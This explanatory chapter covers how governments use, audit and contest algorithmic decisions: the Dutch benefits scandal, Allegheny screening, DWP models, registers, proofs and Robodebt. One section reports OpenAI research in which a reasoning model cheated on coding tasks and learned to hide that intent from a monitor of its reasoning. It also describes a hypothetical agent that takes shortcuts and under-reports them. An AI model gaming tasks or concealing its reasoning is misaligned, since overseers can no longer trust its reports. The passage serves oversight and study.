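From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for a manual check. The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with the highest scores went to an official.

According to Amnesty International, the official reviewing an application received no information about why it had scored highly. The official therefore knew that something might be wrong, but not whether the high score came from an unlikely number of childcare hours or from the parent's nationality. Reviewers can't reject a bad reason if they don't know what it is. They can only search the file for a problem, and a thorough search often finds one.

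Small problems had severe consequences because the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had debts that took over their lives. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

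The model was only one cause. Some of the worst cases began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped the benefits of every parent who used it, regardless of their risk scores. A reviewer who understood the model perfectly might have spared some parents an investigation, but would still have had to apply the repayment rule to the rest. Review of individual cases was too weak to correct either the model or the policy it was used to enforce.

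### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped much better with a faulty system. They take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises a family's records as a risk score from 1 to 20. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation if the score for the risk that authorities will remove a child from home is 18 or higher.

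A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to show the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to move a family across the threshold of 18.

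The screeners clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score put them at or above the threshold. They didn't follow it blindly, though. These are the results for referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

| Displayed score | Share that screeners chose to investigate | Share of investigated cases in which the county then offered services |
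|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The screeners saw similar numbers in both rows, so they must have used other information to judge which families were at greater risk. The last column supports their judgement, because social workers who made visits were more likely to find that those families needed help.

The officials were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the tool showed as above the threshold, and still investigated 57% of those it placed there by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, since even a correct score is only an estimate.

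De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners could correct the tool. The screeners had heard the call, which the model hadn't used. They could also look up the family's original records, which were correct even when the tool had miscounted the information in them. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records, whereas newer staff may not.

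Like the officials in the Dutch case, the screeners didn't get an explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have helped them spot the fault or discouraged them from checking the original records. Independent evidence therefore seems more useful to a reviewer than a better description of what the system did. In the rent office, that would mean putting three months of payslips next to the proposed award.

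The study can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because the county didn't vary them. It does show that trained staff can correct a faulty system in real work with serious consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the view that human review never works. Green accepts the finding but sees it as an exception to most of the evidence.

### Britain tests a model for selecting claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps select claims for review under Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that staff will make all decisions, and that researchers had warned of possible disadvantages for some claimants.

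In October, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the rates. This is compatible with the test because a claim review isn't a fraud investigation. However, a reviewer who suspects fraud passes the claim on to investigators.

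The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme DWP started in 2022. The department chooses claims using simple rules and adds some at random. Claimants have two weeks to send in evidence, and the department can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of people to go through a review in the coming years.

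DWP has good reason to improve how it selects claims for review. It completed 924,000 reviews in 2024–25 and found that 20% of the claims were incorrect. A random sample for its annual statistics found errors in 24%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the random sample counted errors as small as 10 pence and the reviews targeted larger ones. Still, about 740,000 people went through a review that found nothing wrong. If a model raised the share of reviews that found an incorrect claim to 30%, DWP could find as many incorrect claims with 308,000 fewer reviews.

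The promise that staff will make all decisions does little to help people the model selects by mistake. They have to find documents and attend an interview before anyone decides whether their claim is correct. The interviewer may not be able to make that decision, because DWP has outsourced many of the reviews and the contractor's staff must hand over any case that needs a decision on entitlement.

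DWP has already found a way to reduce automation bias in another system. Since 2022 it has used a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit. Caseworkers receive the flagged requests mixed with randomly selected ones, and they aren't told which are which or shown risk scores, so they can't defer to a score. The mixture also lets DWP compare the model with random selection, and the National Audit Office reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk.

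The savings have been modest. In a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official put them at less than £5 million over three years (Schofield, 2025). They came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them, which works out at no more than about £700 per request.

The model also flagged too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from foreign nationals, given how often staff confirmed fraud in those groups. Caseworkers could approve each legitimate request, typically after a delay of one day, but they couldn't have seen the pattern in their own cases. DWP found it by comparing totals. It could check only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few claimants had answered its questions about the others.

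The new test could use the same mixture of flagged and random claims. DWP would need to count errors of the same size in both groups and publish how often each group of claimants went through a review that found nothing.

### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Correcting patterns like the one in the advances model requires someone who can change or reject the whole system. Green therefore proposes a shift from human review to *institutional oversight*, in which bodies such as legislatures and the public control whether and how an agency uses a system.

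Under this proposal, an agency first has to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on human judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs much judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
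| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on human review would have to show that reviewers can do the job. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and continued monitoring after it goes live. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

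Amsterdam did some of this when it tested Smart Check and its own caseworkers, but elected council members never got a vote. Under Green's proposal, they could have refused the pilot or demanded clearer conditions for ending it.

Some evidence of how well reviewers catch errors is cheap to collect, which partly answers the obvious objection about cost. If the rent office plants 100 varied wrong decisions and its reviewers catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At six minutes each, the checks take ten hours in total, which is little extra work for an office with seven full-time reviewers.

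It is hard to know whether experiments predict what officials will do at work. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. A misleading experiment could therefore lead an agency to reject a useful tool or approve a harmful one. A small live trial would help, but Green's proposal requires evidence before an agency puts the system into practice.

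The proposal also requires the agency to justify using the algorithm but lets the existing process continue untested, even though that process may be biased, as Amsterdam's was. A fairer rule would require the agency to measure both and to use the algorithm if it is clearly better.

Public approval could also become a formality. A city council that receives 40 reports of 100 pages each has too little time to examine them properly, much like a reviewer with six minutes per claim. AI-written submissions can overwhelm a public consultation, and a majority may approve a system whose mistakes harm other people. The Dutch parliament had itself pressed for tougher action against benefit fraud before it condemned the results.

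Even a well-chosen system will get some cases wrong, so institutional oversight can't replace the reviewer entirely. Green would keep human review but stop assuming that it works. A council can require the rent office to test its reviewers and give them enough time, but someone still has to check the claimant's earlier payslips and notice the overtime.

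## What audits and proofs can establish

An official who notices the overtime in one claimant's payslips corrects only that award. Someone has to examine the whole system to find out whether the agent makes the same mistake in every such claim. An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its operator. What it can establish depends on how much access the auditor has.

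### Five levels of access

| What the auditor sees | Questions it can answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A published description | What is the system for, which data does it use, and who is responsible? | Whether the description is accurate and up to date |
| Outputs only | How often does it select each group? Does its answer change if one fact in a test case changes? | The reasons, and its behaviour in untested cases |
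| Code and data | Does the software follow the stated rule? Which past cases shaped it? | What staff do with the results |
| Model internals (the numbers a model has learned) | How much does each input count? | In large models, most of the reasons |
| Records of use | What did the system do in real cases, and what happened next? | What would have happened without it |

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, shows how little a description can guarantee. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it stopped the pilot, and marked the software as out of use. But the entry still contains the claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process and picks out doubtful applications better than staff do. It leaves out the pilot's results, which undercut both claims, so someone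 who read only the register might think the city had stopped a successful pilot.

An auditor with access to outputs could submit two applications that differ only in nationality. If the score stays the same, the model isn't using nationality directly, at least in that case. It could still be using something that often goes with nationality, such as the number of past addresses. Comparing how often the system selects real applicants from each group would show any resulting gap, but not its cause.

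Outputs alone probably wouldn't have exposed a fault that inspectors found in software used by the Dutch probation service. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service uses the software in about 44,000 cases a year to help predict reoffending, and that judges use the resulting reports to decide on sentences and early release. Since 2018, one of its algorithms had applied the formula for convicted people to suspects, and vice versa. It also ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. The inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, but some error is expected in predicting reoffending, so that rate doesn't point to swapped formulas. An auditor could find the swap by comparing the code with the documents that explain which formula belongs to which group.

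For a simple formula, reading the code is much the same as inspecting the internals. A language model's code shows how to combine billions of learned numbers, but not what rule they amount to. Researchers can connect some patterns in those numbers to recognisable ideas, but they can't yet translate a whole model, and many suppliers don't give customers the numbers at all. Government auditors have often had an easier job. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the court could analyse all the algorithms it examined.

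Auditors can answer some questions only from records of use, however much code they read. An auditor who read the rent agent's instructions and permissions would learn that it could email employers, but would need the logs to learn that it had done so.

### How many cases an audit needs

Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports. An auditor who wanted to detect a gap of that size would need a certain number of applicants in each group:

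n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects two choices: a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, and a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The formula gives:

7.85 × (0.1455 + 0.1182) ÷ 0.0398² ≈ 1,300 applicants in each group

The formula squares the gap, so a smaller gap requires a much larger sample. If the first rate were 15.7%, the gap would be half as large and the auditor would need about 4,900 applicants in each group.

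Small groups are harder still. These are the chances of detecting the same gap among 1,600 applicants, about as many as in Amsterdam's pilot, depending on how many belong to the group that the model treats worse:

| Applicants in that group | Everyone else | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 59% |
| 400 | 1,200 | 46% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 17% |
| 50 | 1,550 | 11% |

For a group of 50, the audit is hardly better than guessing, since it would report a gap 5% of the time even if none existed. The model would have to wrongly flag about 32% of such a group, more than twice the rate for everyone else, before the auditor had an 80% chance of noticing. However many people are in the comparison group, the auditor still needs about 720 in the smaller group to detect the original gap.

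To study a small group, an auditor can combine several years of cases, if the system hasn't changed much over that time, or re-examine every case from the group and only a sample of the rest. An auditor with access to the software can also run it on thousands of existing applications, change one fact in each, and count how often the result changes. This test doesn't require many real applicants from the group, but it finds only the effect of the changed fact. An audit that reports no gap should also report the smallest gap it could reliably have found.

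### Tests that outsiders design and the agency runs

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving applicants' records to journalists. The city instead agreed to a form of *remote testing* with Lighthouse Reports. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only totals.

For each test, the city counted the model's correct and incorrect decisions, dividing applicants in eight ways, including by gender, citizenship and parenthood. It did this for data from the model's development, the first trial and the live pilot, and compared the model before and after the correction for bias. The journalists could therefore track the bias from one stage to the next without opening any applicant's file.

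The outside reviewers had to trust the city, which could have sent them incorrect or even invented numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports. They were more worried that the city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis. It couldn't recreate how it had split the data for training and testing, and its figures for the corrected model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but outsiders can't be very certain of test results that the agency itself can't reproduce.

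An agency could reduce the trust required by publishing a *hash* of its model and data before it sees the tests. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A public auditor with legal access could later rerun a few of the tests on files with the same hash. This would catch an agency that swapped its data after seeing the tests, but not one whose data was wrong from the start.

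Even totals can reveal private information. An outsider who knows how many of a neighbourhood's 51 applicants the model flagged, and how many of the 50 non-Belgian applicants it flagged, can subtract to learn whether it flagged the one Belgian. An agency can withhold small totals or add random noise to them, but both make it harder to check how the model treats small groups.

### What Dutch auditors found

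The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines the government's spending and performance, can look inside agencies in a way journalists can't. In 2021 it drew up basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. It then chose nine algorithms in use to test against them, looking for those with a large effect on people or a high risk of irresponsible use (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The full report covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

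Only three of the nine met all the requirements, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks benefit payments. The other six had a variety of problems:

- The police didn't check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely.
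- The office for identity data couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. It had outsourced the work.
- That office and the migration directorate had no agreement with their suppliers about who was responsible for what.
- Six organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

Most of these are failures of ordinary management, and an agency could fix them without new mathematics. The court deliberately looked for risky systems, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole government. A pass means that the agency has the main risks under control, not that the algorithm's decisions are right.

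The minister responsible for digital government took immediate action after the audit, but the court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warned that switching off algorithms has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

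The Netherlands Court of Audit's later, wider study, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because they had never set a goal. For more than half of all the systems, they hadn't weighed the risks against the benefits. The court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

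Few systems receive a detailed audit. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the government to parliament, reports that the court examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit. About a third of the 433 systems do more than improve internal processes, and at that rate the court would need almost 50 years to examine each of those once.

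In 2026 the court examined iTrechter, which Dutch police use to analyse data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* describes how a motorway team uses the software to compare passing vehicles with profiles of suspicious behaviour. Officers decide which hits to follow up. The court tested the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may be used for more than a year.

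But the team doesn't record what its hits lead to. The court therefore couldn't tell how many hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had uncovered a crime. The police could show that they had thought carefully about each profile, but not that the profiles worked. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO* describes a similar difficulty with Dutch customs checks on exports. The court found it hard to establish how far the checks prevent the misuse of goods abroad, and asked for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses.

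A single verdict of "mostly under control" would have left out several problems with iTrechter that the court described in its answers to parliament. According to those answers, published in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a profile based on behaviour happens to single out one group. About half of the profiles the court examined included no explicit justification for needing the personal data they used. The police had also never carried out the legally required data protection assessment.

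### How complete the registers are

The main argument for public registers is that auditors and citizens can't ask about a system they don't know exists. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the Dutch register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, an increase of 37%. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined.

It is harder to say what share of Dutch government algorithms that represents, because nobody has a full list. The best evidence is the court's 2024 survey, in which only 5% of the AI systems that organisations reported were in the register. Coverage has probably improved since then, but the register's growth doesn't show by how much, because it also includes simpler algorithms and local governments. In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) called for compulsory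 registration by government organisations.

Britain publishes records of its systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but a count of those records leaves out systems that nobody has recorded. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, puts public contracts for AI at over 1,500, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. One contract can cover several systems, or none that affects individual citizens, so the number of records needn't match the number of contracts. The paper recommends regular audits of systems in use, and expert technical evidence to help courts when someone challenges a system.

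A compulsory register would be more complete but not necessarily more accurate. Amsterdam registered Smart Check, and its entry is still misleading. It would help if each entry had to include the latest test results and a deadline for the agency to update them.

### Why no checker works for every program

An auditor's tests cover only some of the situations a system can encounter. A better tool would be a checker that could always correctly determine whether any given program would ever do something forbidden, such as paying someone more than €500.

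No such checker can exist. If it did, someone could take any program P that makes no payments and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P.
2. When P finishes, pay €501.

The new program makes a forbidden payment only if P finishes, so the checker's result for the new program would show whether P finishes or runs forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can answer that question correctly for every program.

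Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this far beyond payments. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to AI that could harm people. It considers a containment program that would examine an AI system and its input, and stop the system if it was going to cause harm. The proof replaces the forbidden payment with a harmful act. A containment program that always judged correctly would also solve Turing's problem, so no such program can exist.

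The result is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that always gives the right answer for every possible program. A checker could still answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and an agency could refuse to run anything not rated "safe". The agency would reject some harmless programs, but this matters little for payment software, which programmers can rewrite until the checker can verify it. For a large language model, the answer would nearly always be "don't know", because nobody has a good method for analysing such a model. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works for a particular model.

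### Proofs about one program

Proving something about a short, restricted program can be easy. The rent office could calculate every award with this line:

award = the larger of 0 and [the smaller of 500 and (500 − 0.5 × (income − 1,200))]

The award is the smaller of €500 and another amount, so no claimant can receive more than €500. It also can't be negative, and it can't rise when income rises. These proofs hold for every income, whereas a test of a thousand incomes would leave others unchecked.

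An optimiser's answer can also come with a proof. In the example of the ten food inspectors, nobody has to score all eleven splits to confirm that six in North and four in South is the best. The sixth inspector in North finds 10 violations, and so does the fourth in South. A seventh in North would find 8, and a fifth in South would find 9. Moving one inspector therefore loses 10 violations and gains at most 9, and moving more makes things worse, because each extra inspector finds fewer than the one before.

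An auditor can check that an assignment is the best one even when there are too many alternatives to list, as in Dantzig's example of 70 men and 70 jobs. The optimiser gives each man and each job a number. If, for every possible pair, the man's number plus the job's number is at least the value of that man in that job, no assignment can be worth more than the total of all 140 numbers. An assignment worth exactly that total is therefore the best. The auditor can confirm this with 4,900 comparisons and some addition, without trusting the software that did the search.

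These proofs cover only the stated property and the program analysed. The rent formula can be correct while the income entered into it is wrong. The proof about the inspectors doesn't show that counting violations is a good way to prevent illness. In the probation case, a proof that both formulas calculated correctly would not have shown that each was being used on the wrong people. An auditor also has to check that the agency is running the version the proof covers.

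For an AI agent, the most useful proofs are about the software around the model. The office can prove that the payment software rejects any monthly award above €500, even though it can't prove what amounts the model will output. It would still need other checks to find awards that are too low.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an auditor a valuable record of how the model used its information. The rent agent might write that March looks unusually high but that the tax record is the quickest source, which would lead the auditor to the mistake. But the written reasoning may not be a full account of how the model reached its answer.

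A model may solve a problem without writing down every step, and training might also teach it to leave things out. An auditor should therefore treat the written reasoning as a lead and compare it with what the model did.

Developers can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence when they try to improve its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI with a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A second model that read its reasoning was much better at catching the cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. This is a Goodhart effect, because the training penalised a sign of cheating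 instead of the cheating itself.

An office that sees fewer admissions in its logs therefore can't assume that its agent has improved. Suppose the rent agent takes a shortcut in 100 claims a month and mentions it in 80. After an update, it mentions shortcuts in only 30. It may now take shortcuts in about 38 claims and mention them at the same rate as before, or it may still take them in 100 and leave 70 unmentioned. The office has to compare a random sample of claims with the original documents to find out. It should also avoid rewarding the agent for reasoning that looks good, because reasoning trained to look good is no longer useful as evidence.

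### Could AI make the state easier to inspect?

Human offices are hard to inspect too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Complex problems need expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public can't easily understand what experts do. They have therefore settled for checking whether the agency followed procedure by keeping a record, giving reasons and answering objections.

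Procedure has itself become a burden. In Caputo's example, a recent change to a single number, the American limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and produced 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. Judges still couldn't easily tell whether the number was right. During an earlier dispute over air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

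Caputo thinks AI could lower the cost of understanding such decisions. Agencies could use it to process claims and comments, and their overseers could use it to question the record, find the assumptions that matter and test them. Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with it:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- If an update to a model effectively changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure.
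- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards, instead of deferring to its expertise.

The argument is strongest for large numbers of routine decisions, such as benefit claims, as Caputo recognises. An auditor can give software the same 1,000 files twice, changing only the claimant's nationality the second time. Caseworkers would remember the files, get tired or realise they were being tested. The auditor can also test an old version of the software years later, but can't question an official as they were in 2018. One audit can cover thousands of decisions. American federal agencies have reported over 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so this could save a lot of work.

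Caputo is more cautious about decisions that depend on disputed science, and warns against letting AI settle conflicts of values, where it could make a political choice look neutral. In the most ambitious and speculative part of the argument, Caputo suggests that better alignment and interpretability research might eventually let overseers verify that a system pursued only lawful aims and considered only relevant facts, which nobody can do with a human official. In OpenAI's experiment, training made the model's written reasoning look better while the cheating continued, which is a reason for caution.

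Systems that can be inspected often aren't. The probation service's formulas were simple enough for anyone with access to check, yet they stayed the wrong way round for years. The motorway police could have recorded what their hits led to but did not. AI tools may make inspection easier, but an overseer who relies on one model to explain another's decisions also has to check the explanations, especially if both models come from the same supplier and could share blind spots.

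If courts deferred to audits, agencies would also have a strong reason to seek good results, and they might choose tests they expect to pass. Amsterdam's corrected model did well in the city's own tests before the pilot. A court that deferred to those results in early 2023 would have approved the model just before its bias reversed on real applicants. Courts could limit this risk by deferring only while the agency keeps publishing results from actual use, and by giving more weight to tests chosen by someone outside the agency.

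## How citizens contest decisions

A system may go unaudited for years, and an audit doesn't repay anyone. A claimant whose rent support is €150 a month too low needs a correction now, and she will probably have to ask for it herself. She already knows facts about her case that an auditor would have to find out, such as that she worked overtime in March.

### Five steps to a correction

To get her award corrected, and to stop the same thing happening to other people, the claimant would have to:

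1. find out that software worked out her award
2. get the reasons, including the income figure behind the award
3. ask the office to reconsider
4. appeal to a tribunal or court if it refuses
5. get the office to change the rule or the software

She can get her own money back without the last step, but other people who work overtime can't.

People drop out at every stage of contesting a decision. If half of those with a wrong decision gave up at each of the first four steps, only one in 16 would get a ruling. An office that judged its accuracy by the appeals it lost would then badly underestimate its errors. Giving up can be sensible. Few people would spend a day fighting over €20, but an office that makes the same €20 mistake with 50,000 people wrongly keeps €1 million.

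### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how people can keep winning appeals while the rule they are appealing against stays in use. The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had understated their earnings. It already compared its records with the tax office's, and staff looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Under Robodebt, software did most of this work:

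1. It compared the income a person had reported with the income employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If the two differed, it sent the person a letter asking for an explanation.
3. If the person didn't answer or couldn't prove otherwise, it divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period, often a whole year.
4. It recalculated the benefit from this average and demanded the difference, in many cases with a 10% penalty.

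Australian benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the average was often wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (These rates are invented.) A woman is out of work for half the year and then earns $1,200 a fortnight for the other half:

| | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $0 | $1,200 |
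| Correct benefit | $500 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit after averaging | $250 | $250 |

She claims only for the 13 fortnights she is out of work, reports her income correctly and receives $6,500, or $500 a fortnight. The software treats her as having earned $600 in each of those fortnights, which would have entitled her to only $250. It calculates a debt of 13 × $250, or $3,250, although she owes nothing. A penalty raises the amount she has to pay to $3,575.

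The average also implies that she should have received $250 in every fortnight she worked. Over the whole year that comes to 26 × $250 = $6,500, the amount she received. The debt appears only because the software applies the average to just the half of the year when she claimed.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns $600 every fortnight, but it works badly for people with irregular work, which is common among those who need benefits. According to Austaxpolicy, it also works poorly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

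Robodebt was an automated system that followed fixed rules, not an optimiser. The inquiry into the scheme called it a "system of business rules" and extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Its fixed rules should have made it relatively easy to contest, since anyone who knew about the income averaging could explain the fault in a sentence.

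### Warnings and tribunal rulings

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should look into the necessary changes to policy and law. By early March the cabinet proposal stated that no new law was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

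In trials during 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department still launched the online system in full in September 2016, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. It omitted the compliance team's telephone number from the letters so that people would respond online. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

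Many people didn't know they had a debt or couldn't tell how it had been calculated. InnovationAus reports that Deanna Amato found out about a debt of $2,754 only when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709, because the letters had gone to an old address. The department's debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so people who received them couldn't tell what to dispute. Others no longer had payslips from five years earlier, and the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months.

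Some people nevertheless reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful, and did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records about 29 such decisions by 30 May 2017. The total eventually reached 431, or 424 according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Another 114 rulings accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that they had not considered the relevant law.

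The ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, could have stopped the scheme in 2017 but concluded that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers then cited the ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

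Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017. A journal article he published the next year had more effect inside the government than the five rulings. The article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services to ask outside solicitors for advice. In a draft from August 2018, the solicitors concluded that the law didn't allow this kind of averaging. The department never had the draft finalised and didn't act on it.

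### Two court cases and the repayments

In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Government lawyers in the first case, Masterton, advised that averaging couldn't prove the debt. The department then recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method.

The department tried something similar with Amato. Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019) reports that a recalculation reduced the overpayment from $2,754 to $1.48, and the department wiped the debt. Amato's lawyers continued anyway. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. Eight days later, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, it accepted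 a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

A class action began on the day of the announcement. These are the totals from the two judgments that approved settlements, with the number of registered claimants from Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*:

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts | at least $1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
| Money recovered from them | about $751 million | about 381,000 |
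| Settlement of 2021, including legal costs | $112 million | about 394,000 |
| Further settlement of 2026, including costs | up to $548.5 million | about 125,000 registered |

The royal commission's totals are slightly lower, at $746 million refunded and $1.751 billion in debts written off.

The commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made the second settlement possible. In 2021 the judge had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The commission could demand documents, and it published thousands that the class action lawyers had never seen. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia allowed a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully, and approved the larger sum without a trial of that claim. People who had paid an unlawful debt can take $1,750 without giving evidence,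 or ask for an individual assessment that might bring more. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes roughly $1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

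The repayments also show how much a remedy's reach depends on whether the government or citizens have to act. The government started making refunds in July 2020 without waiting for people to prove anything, and by the time it settled the class action it had returned $707.9 million, or 94% of the money. People had to register for the new compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026, and the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. Even if all 125,000 people who registered had received unlawful debts, they would make up only 29% of the people who received such debts.

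### Why individual wins did not change the rule

When the tribunal rejected a debt, the department recalculated that debt but kept using averaging to calculate everyone else's. It could afford to, because the tribunal made only about one ruling on averaging for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. The average debt was about $4,070, so losing 431 cases of that size would have cost the department less than $1.8 million, compared with the $751 million it recovered.

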